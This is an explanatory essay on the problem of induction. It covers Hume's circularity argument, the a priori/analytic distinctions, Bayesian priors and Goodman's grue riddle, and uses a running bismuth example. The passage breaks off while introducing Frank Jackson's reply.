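# The Problem of Induction and Whether Empirical Science Can Avoid A Priori Reasoning

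## What would it mean for science to need a priori reasoning?

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies reasoning from things people have observed to things they have not. The Scottish philosopher David Hume posed it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that no appeal to past observation can justify such reasoning without assuming what it is supposed to show. Nearly every scientific result goes beyond the data behind it, so the problem challenges the popular view that scientists owe everything they know about the world to observation. If observation alone cannot justify conclusions that go beyond it, then either something else justifies them or they are unjustified.

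A priori justification is support that does not come from observation. Philosophers still disagree about whether science needs it, partly because they conflate several meanings of "a priori". A single example from ordinary chemistry is enough to distinguish these meanings.

### From the sample to the rest

Suppose a chemist finds that twelve samples of the metal bismuth each melt at 271 °C, and writes in her notes that bismuth melts at 271 °C. Nobody would object, and chemists routinely generalize this way. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher of science John D. Norton describes a chemist who prepares a new salt, looks at the crystals in a few samples, and reports their form as the form of the salt in general. Norton points out elsewhere that textbook melting points also rest on measurements of a few samples.

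The chemist took readings from only twelve samples, but her note also covers the bismuth still in the ground, the bismuth that nobody will ever heat, and the bismuth that someone will melt in the year 2300. What justifies her inference from the twelve samples to the rest?

She might answer that she knows a pure element has only one melting point at a given pressure, and her conclusion does follow from this and her readings. But the claim about elements is itself a generalization. Chemists melted a limited number of samples of a limited number of elements, such as lead, tin and silver, and then drew a conclusion about all elements. The extra premise therefore rests on the same kind of inference as the one she used it to justify. We can ask what justified the chemists' inference, and then ask the same about the next answer. Either the answers never end, or they go in a circle, or they stop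 at a claim that we can still ask her to support.

Some vocabulary makes this easier to discuss. An inference is deductive when the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion. "All bismuth melts at 271 °C, this lump is bismuth, so this lump melts at 271 °C" is deductive. Deduction is safe because it adds nothing: whoever accepts the premises has already accepted the conclusion, perhaps without noticing. An inference is ampliative when its conclusion contains more than its premises do, so that the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. The chemist's step from twelve samples to all bismuth is ampliative. So is a doctor's step from a set of symptoms to the disease that would best explain them. Induction is ampliative inference from observed cases to unobserved cases or to general truths. (Norton applies the word to ampliative inference of every sort, the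 doctor's included.)

A sceptic about induction denies that we have any reason to think the conclusions of ampliative inferences are even probably true. This goes further than saying that such inferences can go wrong, which everybody grants. A chemist can accept a small chance of error about bismuth, but she wants some reason to think that she is probably right.

The meaning of "infer" also matters. In one sense, a person infers whenever one belief leads her to another, however bad the connection. In the sense Norton prefers, to infer is to trace a relation of support between the claims themselves, much as adding seven to five traces a relation between numbers. The problem of induction concerns this relation of support. Psychologists could fully explain how the chemist came to move from a belief about twelve samples to a belief about all of them without settling whether the move was justified.

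### A priori and analytic

A belief is justified a priori when its justification does not depend on observation, and empirically when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* explains the difference with pairs of examples. Anyone who understands the claim that all crows are birds can see that it is true. Understanding the claim that all crows are black is not enough to tell whether it is true, because one also has to look at crows or hear from someone who has.

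A belief can be justified a priori even if people need experience to grasp the ideas involved, as they do with crows and birds, provided they need no further experience to be justified. A priori justification also doesn't bring certainty. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, may well have had a priori justification for believing that every event has a cause, although many physicists now think that some subatomic events happen at random. Experience can even take a priori justification away. Someone who has worked out a proof has a priori justification for believing the theorem, but loses it if excellent mathematicians tell her that the proof is unsound. So a philosopher can think that science rests on something a priori without thinking that no experiment could ever undermine it.

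The distinction between analytic and synthetic claims concerns what it takes for a claim to be true, whereas "a priori" and "empirical" describe how someone can be justified in believing it. An analytic claim is true by logic and meaning alone, while logic and meaning don't settle whether a synthetic claim is true. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic claim and "Pediatricians are rich" as an example of a synthetic one. The German logician Gottlob Frege supplied a test for analytic claims, which is whether substituting synonyms can turn the claim into a truth of logic. Replacing "pediatricians" with its definition turns the first example into "Doctors who specialize in children are doctors", which is a truth of logic because it stays true whatever nouns and verbs one puts into it ("Cats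 that chase mice are cats"). Substituting synonyms cannot turn "Pediatricians are rich" into a truth of logic.

An earlier version of the Stanford entry on the a priori gives a closer pair of examples. "Every effect has a cause" is analytic, because an effect is by definition the result of a cause. "Every event has a cause" is synthetic, because an event is only a change of some kind, and the idea of a change does not include the idea of a cause.

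The chemist's conclusion is synthetic, because there is no contradiction in supposing that a thirteenth sample melts at 300 °C. Defining bismuth as, among other things, a metal that melts at 271 °C would make "all bismuth melts at 271 °C" analytic, but it would not help her predict how an unheated lump of metal will behave. Even if the lump looked, weighed and reacted just like the others, she would still have to ask whether it melts at 271 °C, and therefore whether it is bismuth.

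Few philosophers who accept these distinctions doubt that analytic claims can be justified a priori, or that synthetic claims can be justified empirically. The dispute is over whether any synthetic claims are justified a priori. Kant thought that many were. A standard modern candidate is the claim that no object can be red all over and green all over at the same time. It does not reduce to a truth of logic by Frege's method, yet nobody feels the need to check it by observation.

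### Mathematics, habit and claims about the world

Science uses some reasoning that nobody tests by experiment. A chemist who averages her readings does not defend the arithmetic by pointing to earlier sums that came out right. As the Stanford entry on analyticity observes, mathematicians do not argue that twice two is four because pairs of pairs have so far tended to be quadruples. If "science needs a priori reasoning" meant only this, most empiricists would agree, because they take logic and mathematics to be analytic and so to carry no information about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) traces this view from Hume, who classed mathematics among the "relations of ideas" that we can discover by thought alone, to the twentieth-century philosopher A. J. Ayer, who held that the truths of pure reason are valid only because they lack factual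 content.

Empirical facts become relevant when someone applies mathematics. Two and two make four, but two quarts of alcohol mixed with two quarts of water make less than four quarts.

Not everyone accepts this account of mathematics. Kant held that even 7 + 5 = 12 is synthetic, since the idea of twelve is not contained in the ideas of seven, five and addition. But the problem of induction arises whether or not Kant was right, because mathematics alone cannot connect the chemist's twelve readings with the thirteenth.

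People also mistake inborn habits of expectation for a priori knowledge. Hume thought that habit explains why people expect the future to resemble the past. After seeing flame and heat together many times, a person who sees a flame cannot help expecting heat. In *The Problem of Induction*, a Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Leah Henderson notes that he described this tendency as a kind of natural instinct. If he was right, people do not learn the tendency from experience, and they need it to learn from experience at all.

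Innateness explains where a belief comes from, which is different from showing that the believer has a good reason for it. Someone born with an unshakeable expectation that thunder brings bad luck did not get it from observation, but she has no justification for it of any kind. Conversely, a student who follows a proof at the age of forty gains a priori justification for something she was not born believing. Kant's usage fits this distinction. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori*, when he wrote about the source of knowledge he meant the source of its justification, not of the belief.

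Empiricists have long accepted inborn capacities. The Stanford entry on rationalism and empiricism compares them to digestion, since people are born with organs that can process food but not with the nutrients already inside. Some philosophers hold that an inborn habit can justify beliefs if the habit is reliable. This is a serious proposal, but it makes the justification depend on the habit's reliability, and being inborn would not be enough.

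The remaining kind of a priori justification, which is disputed, is for claims about the world that someone might have reason to believe before looking. In the case of bismuth, one candidate is that unobserved samples of a substance generally resemble the observed ones. Another is that a simple regularity is more likely to hold than one that breaks off on a particular date. A more modest candidate is a limit on confidence rather than a principle. Under this limit, nobody should be almost certain, before any evidence, that melting points will change next Tuesday.

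Laurence BonJour (2005), in *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, distinguishes three main positions. Rationalists hold that a priori justification extends beyond matters of definition to some synthetic claims, or to some degrees of belief in them. Moderate empiricists hold that it covers only analytic claims. Radical empiricists, following W. V. Quine, deny that anything has it, including logic and mathematics. The difference between the two kinds of empiricist doesn't matter for induction, and Michael Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning* (2017), covers both by defining empiricism as the view that no synthetic claim has a priori justification.

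Huemer is a rationalist, but empiricists describe the stakes in much the same way. Norton, who defends a form of empiricism, wrote in a 2025 draft chapter that an inductive step beyond experience cannot rely on an a priori principle, because that would contradict the basic doctrine of empiricism. Some empiricists have been willing to conclude that there is no moral knowledge, or no knowledge of metaphysics, but it is much harder for someone whose model of knowledge is natural science to deny that we know the melting point of bismuth.

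### Degrees of belief

The chemist wants to be probably right, and probability comes in degrees, so much of the modern discussion uses numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone's credence in a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account is their prior, and their credence afterwards is their posterior.

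Bayes' theorem connects them. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, which compare the credence that a claim is true with the credence that it is false. A credence of 0.1 leaves 0.9 for the alternative, so the odds are 1 to 9. In this form the theorem is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. With *h* for the hypothesis, *e* for the evidence, and P(*h* | *e*) for the probability of *h* given *e*, the same equation reads

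P(*h* | *e*) / P(not-*h* | *e*) = [P(*h*) / P(not-*h*)] × [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not-*h*)]

The proof is short. The probability of *h* given *e* is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of *e*, which equals P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e*). The corresponding formula holds for not-*h*. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels P(*e*).

Let *h* be the hypothesis that all bismuth melts at 271 °C, and let *e* be the chemist's twelve matching readings. Suppose her prior for *h* is 0.1. If *h* is true, the probability of *e* is 1, ignoring faulty thermometers. She thinks the probability of *e* would be only 0.01 if *h* were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. Her prior odds were 1 to 9, so her posterior odds are 100 to 9, and her posterior credence is 100/109, about 0.917. Huemer uses the same ratio to show how evidence narrows the range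 of reasonable opinion. On that ratio, if reasonable priors run from 0.1 to 0.9, reasonable posteriors run only from 0.917 to 0.999.

An empiricist can accept all of this arithmetic as analytic, but it is less clear what justifies the numbers that went into it. The chemist did not get her prior of 0.1 from the twelve readings. She did not get the figure of 1 in 100 from them either, and that figure amounts to an opinion about how bismuth would behave if it had no single melting point. She may have got both from earlier experience with metals, but then she must have had some credences before that experience, and one can ask what justified those.

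Huemer counts reasoning as empirical when observation directly justifies its premises, it is not deductive, and it gives adequate justification for its conclusion. He calls empirical reasoning pure if it also does not depend on, or in any other way imply, a priori justification for any synthetic claim. The chemist's reasoning can be empirical, and even pure, without her having thought about any of this. A sceptic who thinks that no ampliative inference ever justifies its conclusion will hold that no reasoning is empirical in this sense. For everyone else, the question is whether successful empirical reasoning depends on any synthetic a priori justification.

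## What did Hume argue, and where is the circle?

Hume's example was bread. We can see a loaf's colour and feel its weight and texture, but we cannot perceive what in it nourishes us, which Hume called its "secret powers". The bread we have eaten so far has nourished us, and we expect another loaf that looks and feels the same to nourish us too. Hume asked what this expectation is based on.

Hume came to the example, in section 4 of the *Enquiry*, through a discussion of cause and effect. He argued that when we believe something we neither perceive nor remember, we infer it from its causal connection with something we do perceive or remember. A man thinks his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there. Hume also argued that we learn what causes what only from experience. Adam could not have worked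 out, by looking at clear, liquid water, that it would suffocate him. Someone who had never seen billiard balls collide could imagine the moving ball bouncing straight back, or both balls stopping dead, and would have no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

Our experience of bread covers only the loaves we have eaten, at the times when we ate them. "Bread like this has always nourished me" and "bread like this will nourish me" are different claims, and a person can accept the first and deny the second without contradiction. Hume granted that people always infer the second from the first, and even that they may "justly" do so, but he asked for the reasoning that connects the two.

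### The dilemma

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, the corresponding section of the *Treatise*, Hume argued that if reason led us to expect future bread to nourish because past bread did, it would have to rely on the principle that cases we have not experienced resemble those we have, and that nature keeps to the same course. Philosophers now call this the Uniformity Principle. With it as an extra premise, the conclusion follows: bread like this has always nourished, unobserved cases resemble observed ones, so the next loaf will nourish.

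We then need a reason to believe the principle, and Hume thought only two kinds of reasoning could supply one. Demonstrative reasoning concerns relations between ideas, as in geometry. Probable reasoning, which he also called "moral", concerns matters of fact.

Hume held that we can demonstrate a claim only if its denial is a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes course. We can clearly imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, or trees that flourish in December and wither in June, even though either would astonish us.

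Probable reasoning starts from what we have observed, and it takes us further only if we suppose that the unobserved resembles the observed. Anyone who defends the Uniformity Principle by probable reasoning is therefore, in Hume's words, "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

In the 2022 revision of her Stanford entry, Henderson sets the argument out as a series of premises and conclusions. Slightly reworded, it runs:

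1. Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
2. The inference from past bread to the next loaf presupposes the Uniformity Principle.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only claims whose denial is a contradiction.
4. The denial of the Uniformity Principle is not a contradiction.
5. So there is no demonstrative argument for the Uniformity Principle (from 3 and 4).
6. Every probable argument for the Uniformity Principle presupposes it.
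7. An argument for a principle may not presuppose that same principle.
8. So there is no probable argument for the Uniformity Principle (from 6 and 7).
9. So there is no argument for it at all (from 1, 5 and 8).
10. If there is no argument for the Uniformity Principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the premises to the conclusion of an inference that presupposes it.
11. So no chain of reasoning leads from past bread to the next loaf (from 2, 9 and 10).
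12. If no chain of reasoning leads from the premises of an inference to its conclusion, the inference is unjustified.
13. So the inference about bread is unjustified (from 11 and 12).

Henderson takes demonstrative arguments to be those that use only a priori reasoning, and probable arguments to be those that draw on experience, because premise 3 would be false if "demonstrative" meant "deductive". The chemist could deduce her law about bismuth from her readings and the claim that each element has a single melting point, even though the law can be denied without contradiction. On Henderson's reading, this deduction counts as probable because the chemist relies on experience for what she believes about elements.

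On this reading, premise 3 is close to the empiricist doctrine that a priori reasoning cannot establish synthetic claims, so an empiricist who uses Hume's argument against rationalism needs independent support for the premise. Hume supported it by arguing that nobody can prove false what we can clearly conceive. He may be right, but a priori justification can fall short of proof. Even though we can imagine snow that burns, we may still have an a priori reason to think it unlikely.

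Critics also question premise 2. Some charge that Hume wrongly inferred that all inductions presuppose the same principle from the claim that each presupposes some principle. But Henderson points out that the argument doesn't need the Uniformity Principle. We cannot demonstrate that the next loaf will nourish us, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it will poison us. If we argue from experience that it will nourish us, we are making the kind of inference we set out to justify. Anyone who drops the principle still has to explain why this circularity is harmless.

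Most later replies to Hume reject one of the premises:

| Who replies | Premise they reject | What they hold instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalists | 3 | Reason can support some claims whose denial is not a contradiction. |
| Those who think induction can support itself | 7 | An argument may use a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. |
| Reliabilists | 12 | Induction justifies beliefs if it tends to yield truths, whether or not anyone can argue for it. |
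| Bayesians who want an a priori solution | 12 | It is enough to show a priori that the conclusion is probable. |
| Norton | 2 | Each induction relies on facts about its own subject. |
| Those who offer a vindication | 12 | Induction can be the best means to our goals even if we cannot show that its conclusions are probable. |
| Popper | None | Science does not need induction. |

### Why a good record does not help

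People who first hear the argument often answer that induction works. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon (1967), in *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*, agreed that this would be the most natural answer if Hume had never written. Scientists have used induction to make impressive predictions and build astonishing machines, and no other method has a comparable record.

But the record consists of past successes, and the sceptic is asking about future ones. "Induction has worked in the cases we have observed, so it will work in the cases we have not" has the same form as the inference about bread, with inductions in place of loaves. Someone who doubts that we can infer anything about the next loaf from the loaves we have eaten has the same reason to doubt that we can infer anything about the next induction from past ones.

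Salmon imagined a crystal gazer who claims that his method is the best way to make predictions. Asked for evidence, he looks into his crystal ball and says that crystal gazing will succeed from now on and that science is about to have a run of failures. If we object that he has usually been wrong in the past, he can reply that we are judging his method by ours, and that if we can use our method to support itself, he can do the same with his.

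An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. The argument from induction's record isn't premise-circular as it stands, because its premise is about the past and its conclusion is about the future. If we add the Uniformity Principle as a premise to close that gap, the argument becomes premise-circular when we offer it in support of the principle. If we leave the principle out, we can reach the conclusion only by generalizing from past cases, which makes the argument rule-circular. Hume wrote as if the two kinds of circularity were the same. Philosophers now seriously dispute whether rule-circularity is as bad as premise-circularity, and the main reason for thinking it is as bad is that the crystal gazer's argument is rule-circular too.

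Appealing to a power in the bread doesn't solve the problem either. In the *Treatise*, Hume considered the reply that past successes reveal a power in the object, and that this power guarantees future successes. A modern reader could identify the power with the bread's starch and protein. Hume granted for the sake of argument that the loaves we ate had such a power. But this shows only that they had it when we ate them. It doesn't give us a reason to think that a similar-looking loaf has it too. We could test the next loaf and find starch, but our reason for expecting starch to nourish us tomorrow is that it has done so until now, so the same question arises about starch. Hume remarked that each answer of this kind raises another question of the same kind, "in infinitum".

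Hume expected readers to say that his own behaviour refuted his doubts, since he ate bread like everybody else. He answered that he was quite satisfied as an agent, but as a philosopher he wanted to know what the inference rests on.

### Custom

Hume concluded that habit, which he also called custom, leads us to expect that bread will nourish us as it has before, since no argument can. He compared such expectations to the love we feel when someone treats us well, which no reasoning can produce or prevent.

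Hume had two pieces of evidence for this. One is that infants and animals learn from experience. A child who has burned herself on a candle keeps her hand away from candles. If a philosopher later finds a subtle argument that links the past to the future, that argument can't be what guides the child. This is persuasive about how the child forms her belief, but it leaves open whether an adult could find a good argument for it later.

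Hume also relied on the effect of repetition. Eggs look as alike as anything does, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same because of that likeness. We become confident only after a long run of similar cases. Hume thought reason would draw the same conclusion from one case as from a hundred exactly like it, just as a geometer learns from one circle what she would learn from all of them. He said he could not imagine any reasoning that treats the two differently, but probability theory now supplies some. If bismuth has no single melting point, twelve matching readings are much less probable than one reading, so the twelve favour the hypothesis of a single melting point more strongly. This weakens this particular argument for custom but leaves the dilemma in place, because the calculation still needs a prior.

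The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the problem of induction points to a passage in the *Treatise* where Hume allows that one careful experiment can reveal a cause. He explained that we then rely on a more general principle, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, for which we have "millions" of experiments. He thought this principle was itself a product of habit.

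Hume thought that custom served people well. In the *Enquiry*, as Henderson notes, he suggested that it may be less prone to error than our slow and fallible reasoning. In the *Treatise*, he gave eight rules for telling causes from coincidences. He plainly thought that some inductions are better than others, which makes it harder to decide what he took his argument to have proved.

### Psychology or justification?

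Scholars disagree about whether Hume concluded that induction is unjustified, and so accepted premise 12 of the reconstruction, or only that people do not arrive at their expectations by reasoning. Henderson reports that Don Garrett and David Owen favor the second reading. They think Hume claimed only that no chain of reasoning leads from our experience of past bread to our expectation about the next loaf, which they take to be a claim in cognitive psychology. Hume's language often supports them. In the *Treatise* he asks whether reason or the imagination "determines" us to make the inference, and in the *Enquiry* he says that we may justly infer the claim about future bread from the claim about past bread.

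This reading doesn't explain why Hume tried to show that the arguments for uniformity were bad ones. People can be persuaded by a circular argument, so he had no need to show this if he only wanted to know what produces our expectations. Loeb (2006), in *Psychology, epistemology, and skepticism in Hume's argument about induction*, argues similarly that a purely psychological reading cannot explain why Hume cared whether an argument for uniformity begs the question. But Loeb also rejects the view that Hume was a sceptic. Hume was trying to build a science of human nature, which has to rely on induction, and he endorses inductions throughout the first book of the *Treatise*. Loeb thinks Hume took it as given that induction is justified and wanted to explain how. *Normativity and probable reasoning* classes Loeb among those who read Hume as an externalist, someone who holds that a belief can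 be justified by facts of which the believer is unaware.

Other scholars read Hume as more of a sceptic. The Internet Encyclopedia, following Barry Stroud, argues on Hume's behalf that we would beg the question again if we defended even the weaker claim that past conjunctions give us a good but inconclusive reason to expect future ones. Peter Millican's *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction* also holds that the doubts are genuinely sceptical, but compatible with Hume's constructive aims. His later paper, *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction* (2012), says that we cannot tell whether Hume was a sceptic about induction until we settle what we mean by a sceptic. Hsueh Qu's *Hume's Positive Argument on Induction* argues that in the *Enquiry* custom justifies our inductions as well as causing them. If Qu is right, Hume was writing about justification and denied only that it comes from reason.

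The problem of induction probably doesn't depend on who is right about this. Anyone who thinks an inference needs a good argument behind it accepts premise 12, and then has to find a fault elsewhere in the reconstruction, whatever Hume believed.

### From bread to every ampliative inference

For more than a century, few philosophers treated the argument as a serious difficulty for science. Kant said that Hume had interrupted his "dogmatic slumber", but according to Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, the charge of circularity then almost disappeared from discussion. In a 2021 draft, Norton went through nineteenth-century books where one would expect to find it. John Stuart Mill used the phrase "the problem of induction" for a different puzzle, which was why one instance is sometimes enough for a generalization while thousands are sometimes too few. He dealt with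 the circle in a late chapter, without mentioning Hume. W. Stanley Jevons wrote at length about induction in three books without mentioning the problem. Even L. A. Selby-Bigge, who edited the 1894 edition of the *Enquiry*, left it out of his twenty-five-page introduction. Norton allows that his sample may have missed something, but David Stove, in *Our Historical Debts to Hume's Argument for Scepticism*, also found that the argument had little immediate or direct influence. Bertrand Russell revived it in a popular book of 1912, and Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, made it central to his work in the 1930s.

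Salmon, a student of Reichenbach, gave the argument its most general form. Hume had assumed that we always go beyond observation by reasoning about causes and effects, expecting like effects from like causes. Scientists also reason in other ways. Charles Darwin, for example, defended natural selection by arguing that a false theory could hardly explain so many kinds of facts so well. He was not simply extending a pattern he had observed.

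Salmon therefore considered ampliative inference in general. Suppose that all the black balls drawn so far from an urn taste of licorice, and we infer that every black ball in the urn does. A deductive justification would show that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, which would make the inference deductive rather than ampliative. A nondeductive justification would itself use an ampliative inference, and we are trying to find out whether any such inference is legitimate. The same reasoning applies to Darwin's inference and to a doctor's diagnosis.

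This version assumes that there are no synthetic a priori truths. If we could know a priori that balls of the same colour in the urn always have the same flavour, our inference would be ampliative and its conclusion would still be guaranteed. Nobody thinks we can know this about balls in an urn, but some philosophers have thought we know more general principles a priori. Salmon accepted the assumption but admitted that it is not easy to defend adequately.

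His argument leaves another gap. There are many kinds of ampliative inference, so perhaps one kind can support another without a circle. For instance, we might trust generalization from samples because the best explanation of a uniform sample is usually a uniform population. Karl Popper had already closed this gap in *Logik der Forschung* (1935), translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He supposed that scientists justify their inductions by a principle of induction. The principle cannot be analytic, because inductions would then be deductions. It is therefore a synthetic claim about cases in general, and if scientists know it from experience, they must have reached it by induction. To justify that induction they need a higher-order principle, and so on without end. The chemist began such a regress when she supported her law about bismuth with a claim about all elements.

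Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had already described such a regress in 1670, according to the Internet Encyclopedia. He argued that the principles behind induction cannot themselves come from induction, because we would need further principles to derive them, and he concluded that reason supplies them. Popper had a technical motive for preferring a regress to a circle. Norton found that in drafts from 1930 to 1933, Popper worried that critics would dismiss talk of a circle as a trick of self-reference, like the sentence "This sentence is false".

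Norton doubts that anyone could continue the regress for long. We might support generalization by inference to the best explanation, support that inference by the rule that we should trust whatever has survived severe tests, and support that rule by probability theory. After that we have more or less run out of rules, and must either reuse an earlier one or stop at one we cannot support.

Popper thought the problem remained even if scientists claimed only that their conclusions were probable, because they would still need a principle for judging how probable the evidence makes a conclusion. Every logic of induction, he wrote, leads "either to an infinite regress, or to the doctrine of apriorism". By apriorism he meant the view, which he attributed to Kant, that the principle of induction is valid a priori. Popper did not think Kant had succeeded in justifying this view, and he decided that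 science would have to do without induction.

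## Why expect the next emerald to be green and not "grue"?

Even if someone answered Hume by showing that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, we would still need to know in which respects they do. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman treated this as a separate problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and called it the new riddle of induction.

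### One set of emeralds, two predictions

Goodman's example was the colour of emeralds. (Strictly, "emerald" means green beryl, so emeralds are green by definition, but philosophers ignore this.) Pick a future moment and call it *t*, say the start of the year 2100. Goodman's new predicate is then:

An object is *grue* if and only if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*.

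A grue object does not have to change colour. A green emerald that someone examined in 1950 is grue and can stay green for ever. A blue sapphire that nobody digs up until 2150 is also grue, and it may have been blue all along.

Now suppose that people have examined a thousand emeralds, all before *t*, and that every one was green. Each of them meets the first half of the definition, so each is also grue. We can therefore use the rule "all observed Fs have been G, so all Fs are G" in two ways:

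1. All the emeralds examined so far have been green. So all emeralds are green.
2. All the emeralds examined so far have been grue. So all emeralds are grue.

Both premises are true, and the arguments differ in a single word. But if nobody examines an emerald until 2101, the first conclusion implies that it is green and the second that it is grue, which means blue, since nobody examined it before *t*. The two conclusions could both be true only if people examined every emerald before *t*, which would leave nothing to predict.

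Similar definitions can be written for any other colour, and for measurements too. The chemist's twelve readings fit "all bismuth melts at 271 °C", but they are equally consistent with "bismuth melts at 271 °C if someone melts it before 2100, and at 300 °C otherwise", and any other number could replace 300.

Whether a deductive argument is valid depends only on its form, so "All emeralds are grue, this is an emerald, so this is grue" is as valid as the same argument about green. Goodman's example shows that we can't identify good inductive arguments by form alone, because the same form gives a good argument with "green" and a bad one with "grue". Norton further concludes that facts about each subject have to justify inductive inferences, which philosophers had expected a general rule to do.

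Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support expecting further instances. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not. Ordinary predicates can also fail to be projectible. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to think other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think the other men are. The riddle is to explain what makes a predicate projectible and how we know which ones are.

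### Bleen

Most people's first thought is that a predicate with a date in its definition must be defective. Goodman replied by defining a companion to "grue". An object is *bleen* if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. He then pointed out that someone who started from "grue" and "bleen" could define our colour words in the same way. Each row of this table defines one word:

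| Word | What the object must be if someone examines it before *t* | What it must be if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | Green | Blue |
| Bleen | Blue | Green |
| Green | Grue | Bleen |
| Blue | Bleen | Grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Jared Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, observes that nobody challenges these definitions, although some philosophers doubt that anyone could have "grue" as a native word. One reason for doubt is that we can tell that an emerald is green just by looking, but we seem to need the date as well to tell that something is grue. This may be a real difference, but it concerns how we detect properties, and it doesn't show that the properties we can detect without knowing the date are the ones that will persist.

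A ban on dates and places would also rule out good predicates. Michael Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, recalls that he lived in three places as a graduate student. "At home" therefore referred to different locations in different years, yet anyone could have predicted he would be at home at the end of the day. For centuries, physicists who followed Aristotle thought that lifeless things naturally move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it. Newton and others had to discover that location doesn't matter to the laws of motion, so we can't dismiss "grue" merely because its definition mentions a time.

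### The history of a word

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, to project from observed cases to unobserved ones. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, we should reject the one whose predicate is less entrenched. People have made predictions with "green" for centuries and hardly ever with "grue", so by Goodman's rule we should expect the next emerald to be green.

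Goodman compared this answer with those of Hume and Kant. Like Hume, he appealed to what has happened repeatedly in the past, but he included our repeated use of certain words. Like Kant, he thought that good induction depends on how we organise what we observe, but he thought this organisation comes from language and could have been different.

We can observe which words people have used, but it is hard to see why their usage should be evidence about emeralds still in the ground. Nor can we favor an entrenched predicate like "green" for its record of prediction, because "grue" has exactly the same record. Whenever someone predicted that a new emerald would be green, and checked it before *t*, the prediction that it would be grue would have come true as well.

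Goodman could reply that he was describing how we tell good inductions from bad ones, and that no further justification is available. He held that we justify a rule of inference by showing that it agrees with the inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows our rules. But on this view, a community that had always used "grue" would be as justified in expecting blue emeralds after *t* as we are in expecting green ones.

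Long use is also a poor guide when science changes. Titelbaum describes a late eighteenth-century chemist deciding whether to use "phlogiston", the established name for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, or Antoine Lavoisier's new word "oxygen". Learning that "phlogiston" was the older word would not help her decide.

### Innate similarity

Quine offered a psychological explanation in a 1969 essay, arguing that people and animals are born with a sense of which things are alike. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, after being rewarded for responding to a red circle, responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some "prior spacing of qualities", he argued, no creature could form a habit, because everything would seem equally like everything else.

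This fills a gap in Hume's account of custom. Hume said we come to expect heat from flame after seeing many similar cases, but this requires us to already see the cases as similar. We need some standard of similarity to form any habit, so we can't have learned all our standards by habit. Quine added that this didn't threaten empiricism, and he was right if empiricism allows inborn capacities.

Quine thought natural selection explains why our sense of similarity works as well as it does. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he also says that as people mature, and later as they do science, they replace their immediate sense of what is alike with groupings based on scientific hypotheses.

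But natural selection has so far operated only before *t*. An ancestor who classified things as grue or not grue would have picked the same fruit as one who classified them as green or not green, and would have left as many children. Biology can still explain why nobody classifies things as grue, since eyes respond to light and not to the date. That explains why we expect green emeralds, but it gives us no reason to think the expectation is correct.

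Our inborn groupings are not especially trustworthy either. Titelbaum points out that "odourless" must have seemed a perfectly natural predicate for most of human history, although the chemicals that people can smell have almost nothing in common. Science does correct such mistakes, as Quine could answer, but scientists have to project some predicates and not others to do it.

### Natural properties

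In 1983, the American philosopher David Lewis argued that every collection of objects, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property, so grue is as genuine a property as green. But he held that some properties are more natural than others. On his view, things that share a natural property resemble each other regardless of what anyone thinks, and the laws of nature concern natural properties. If the natural properties are also the projectible ones, "green" is better than "grue" because of what the world is like.

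Lewis may be right, but we would still need to find out which properties are natural. No observation entails that green is natural and grue is not, so we have to ask which view our evidence favours. Titelbaum imagines Pedro, who accepts that evidence favours one hypothesis over another only in combination with the list of natural properties. Pedro takes the list to be a matter of empirical fact, so he tries to work it out from his evidence, but he needs the list before he can draw any conclusions from that evidence.

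Lewis's account of laws makes this circularity harder to escape. He took the laws to be the regularities in the description of the world that best balances simplicity and strength, and he measured simplicity in a language whose basic words name natural properties. A scientist who doesn't know whether "green" or "grue" names a natural property therefore can't tell which theory is simpler. Titelbaum notes that Lewis often used green and grue to illustrate his distinction but never suggested that it solved Goodman's problem.

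### If nobody had looked

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that the grue problem comes from how we got our sample, so we don't need a list of good predicates to solve it. Suppose every lobster you have seen was cooked and red. You shouldn't conclude that all lobsters are red, because you know that the ones you saw would not have been red if nobody had cooked them.

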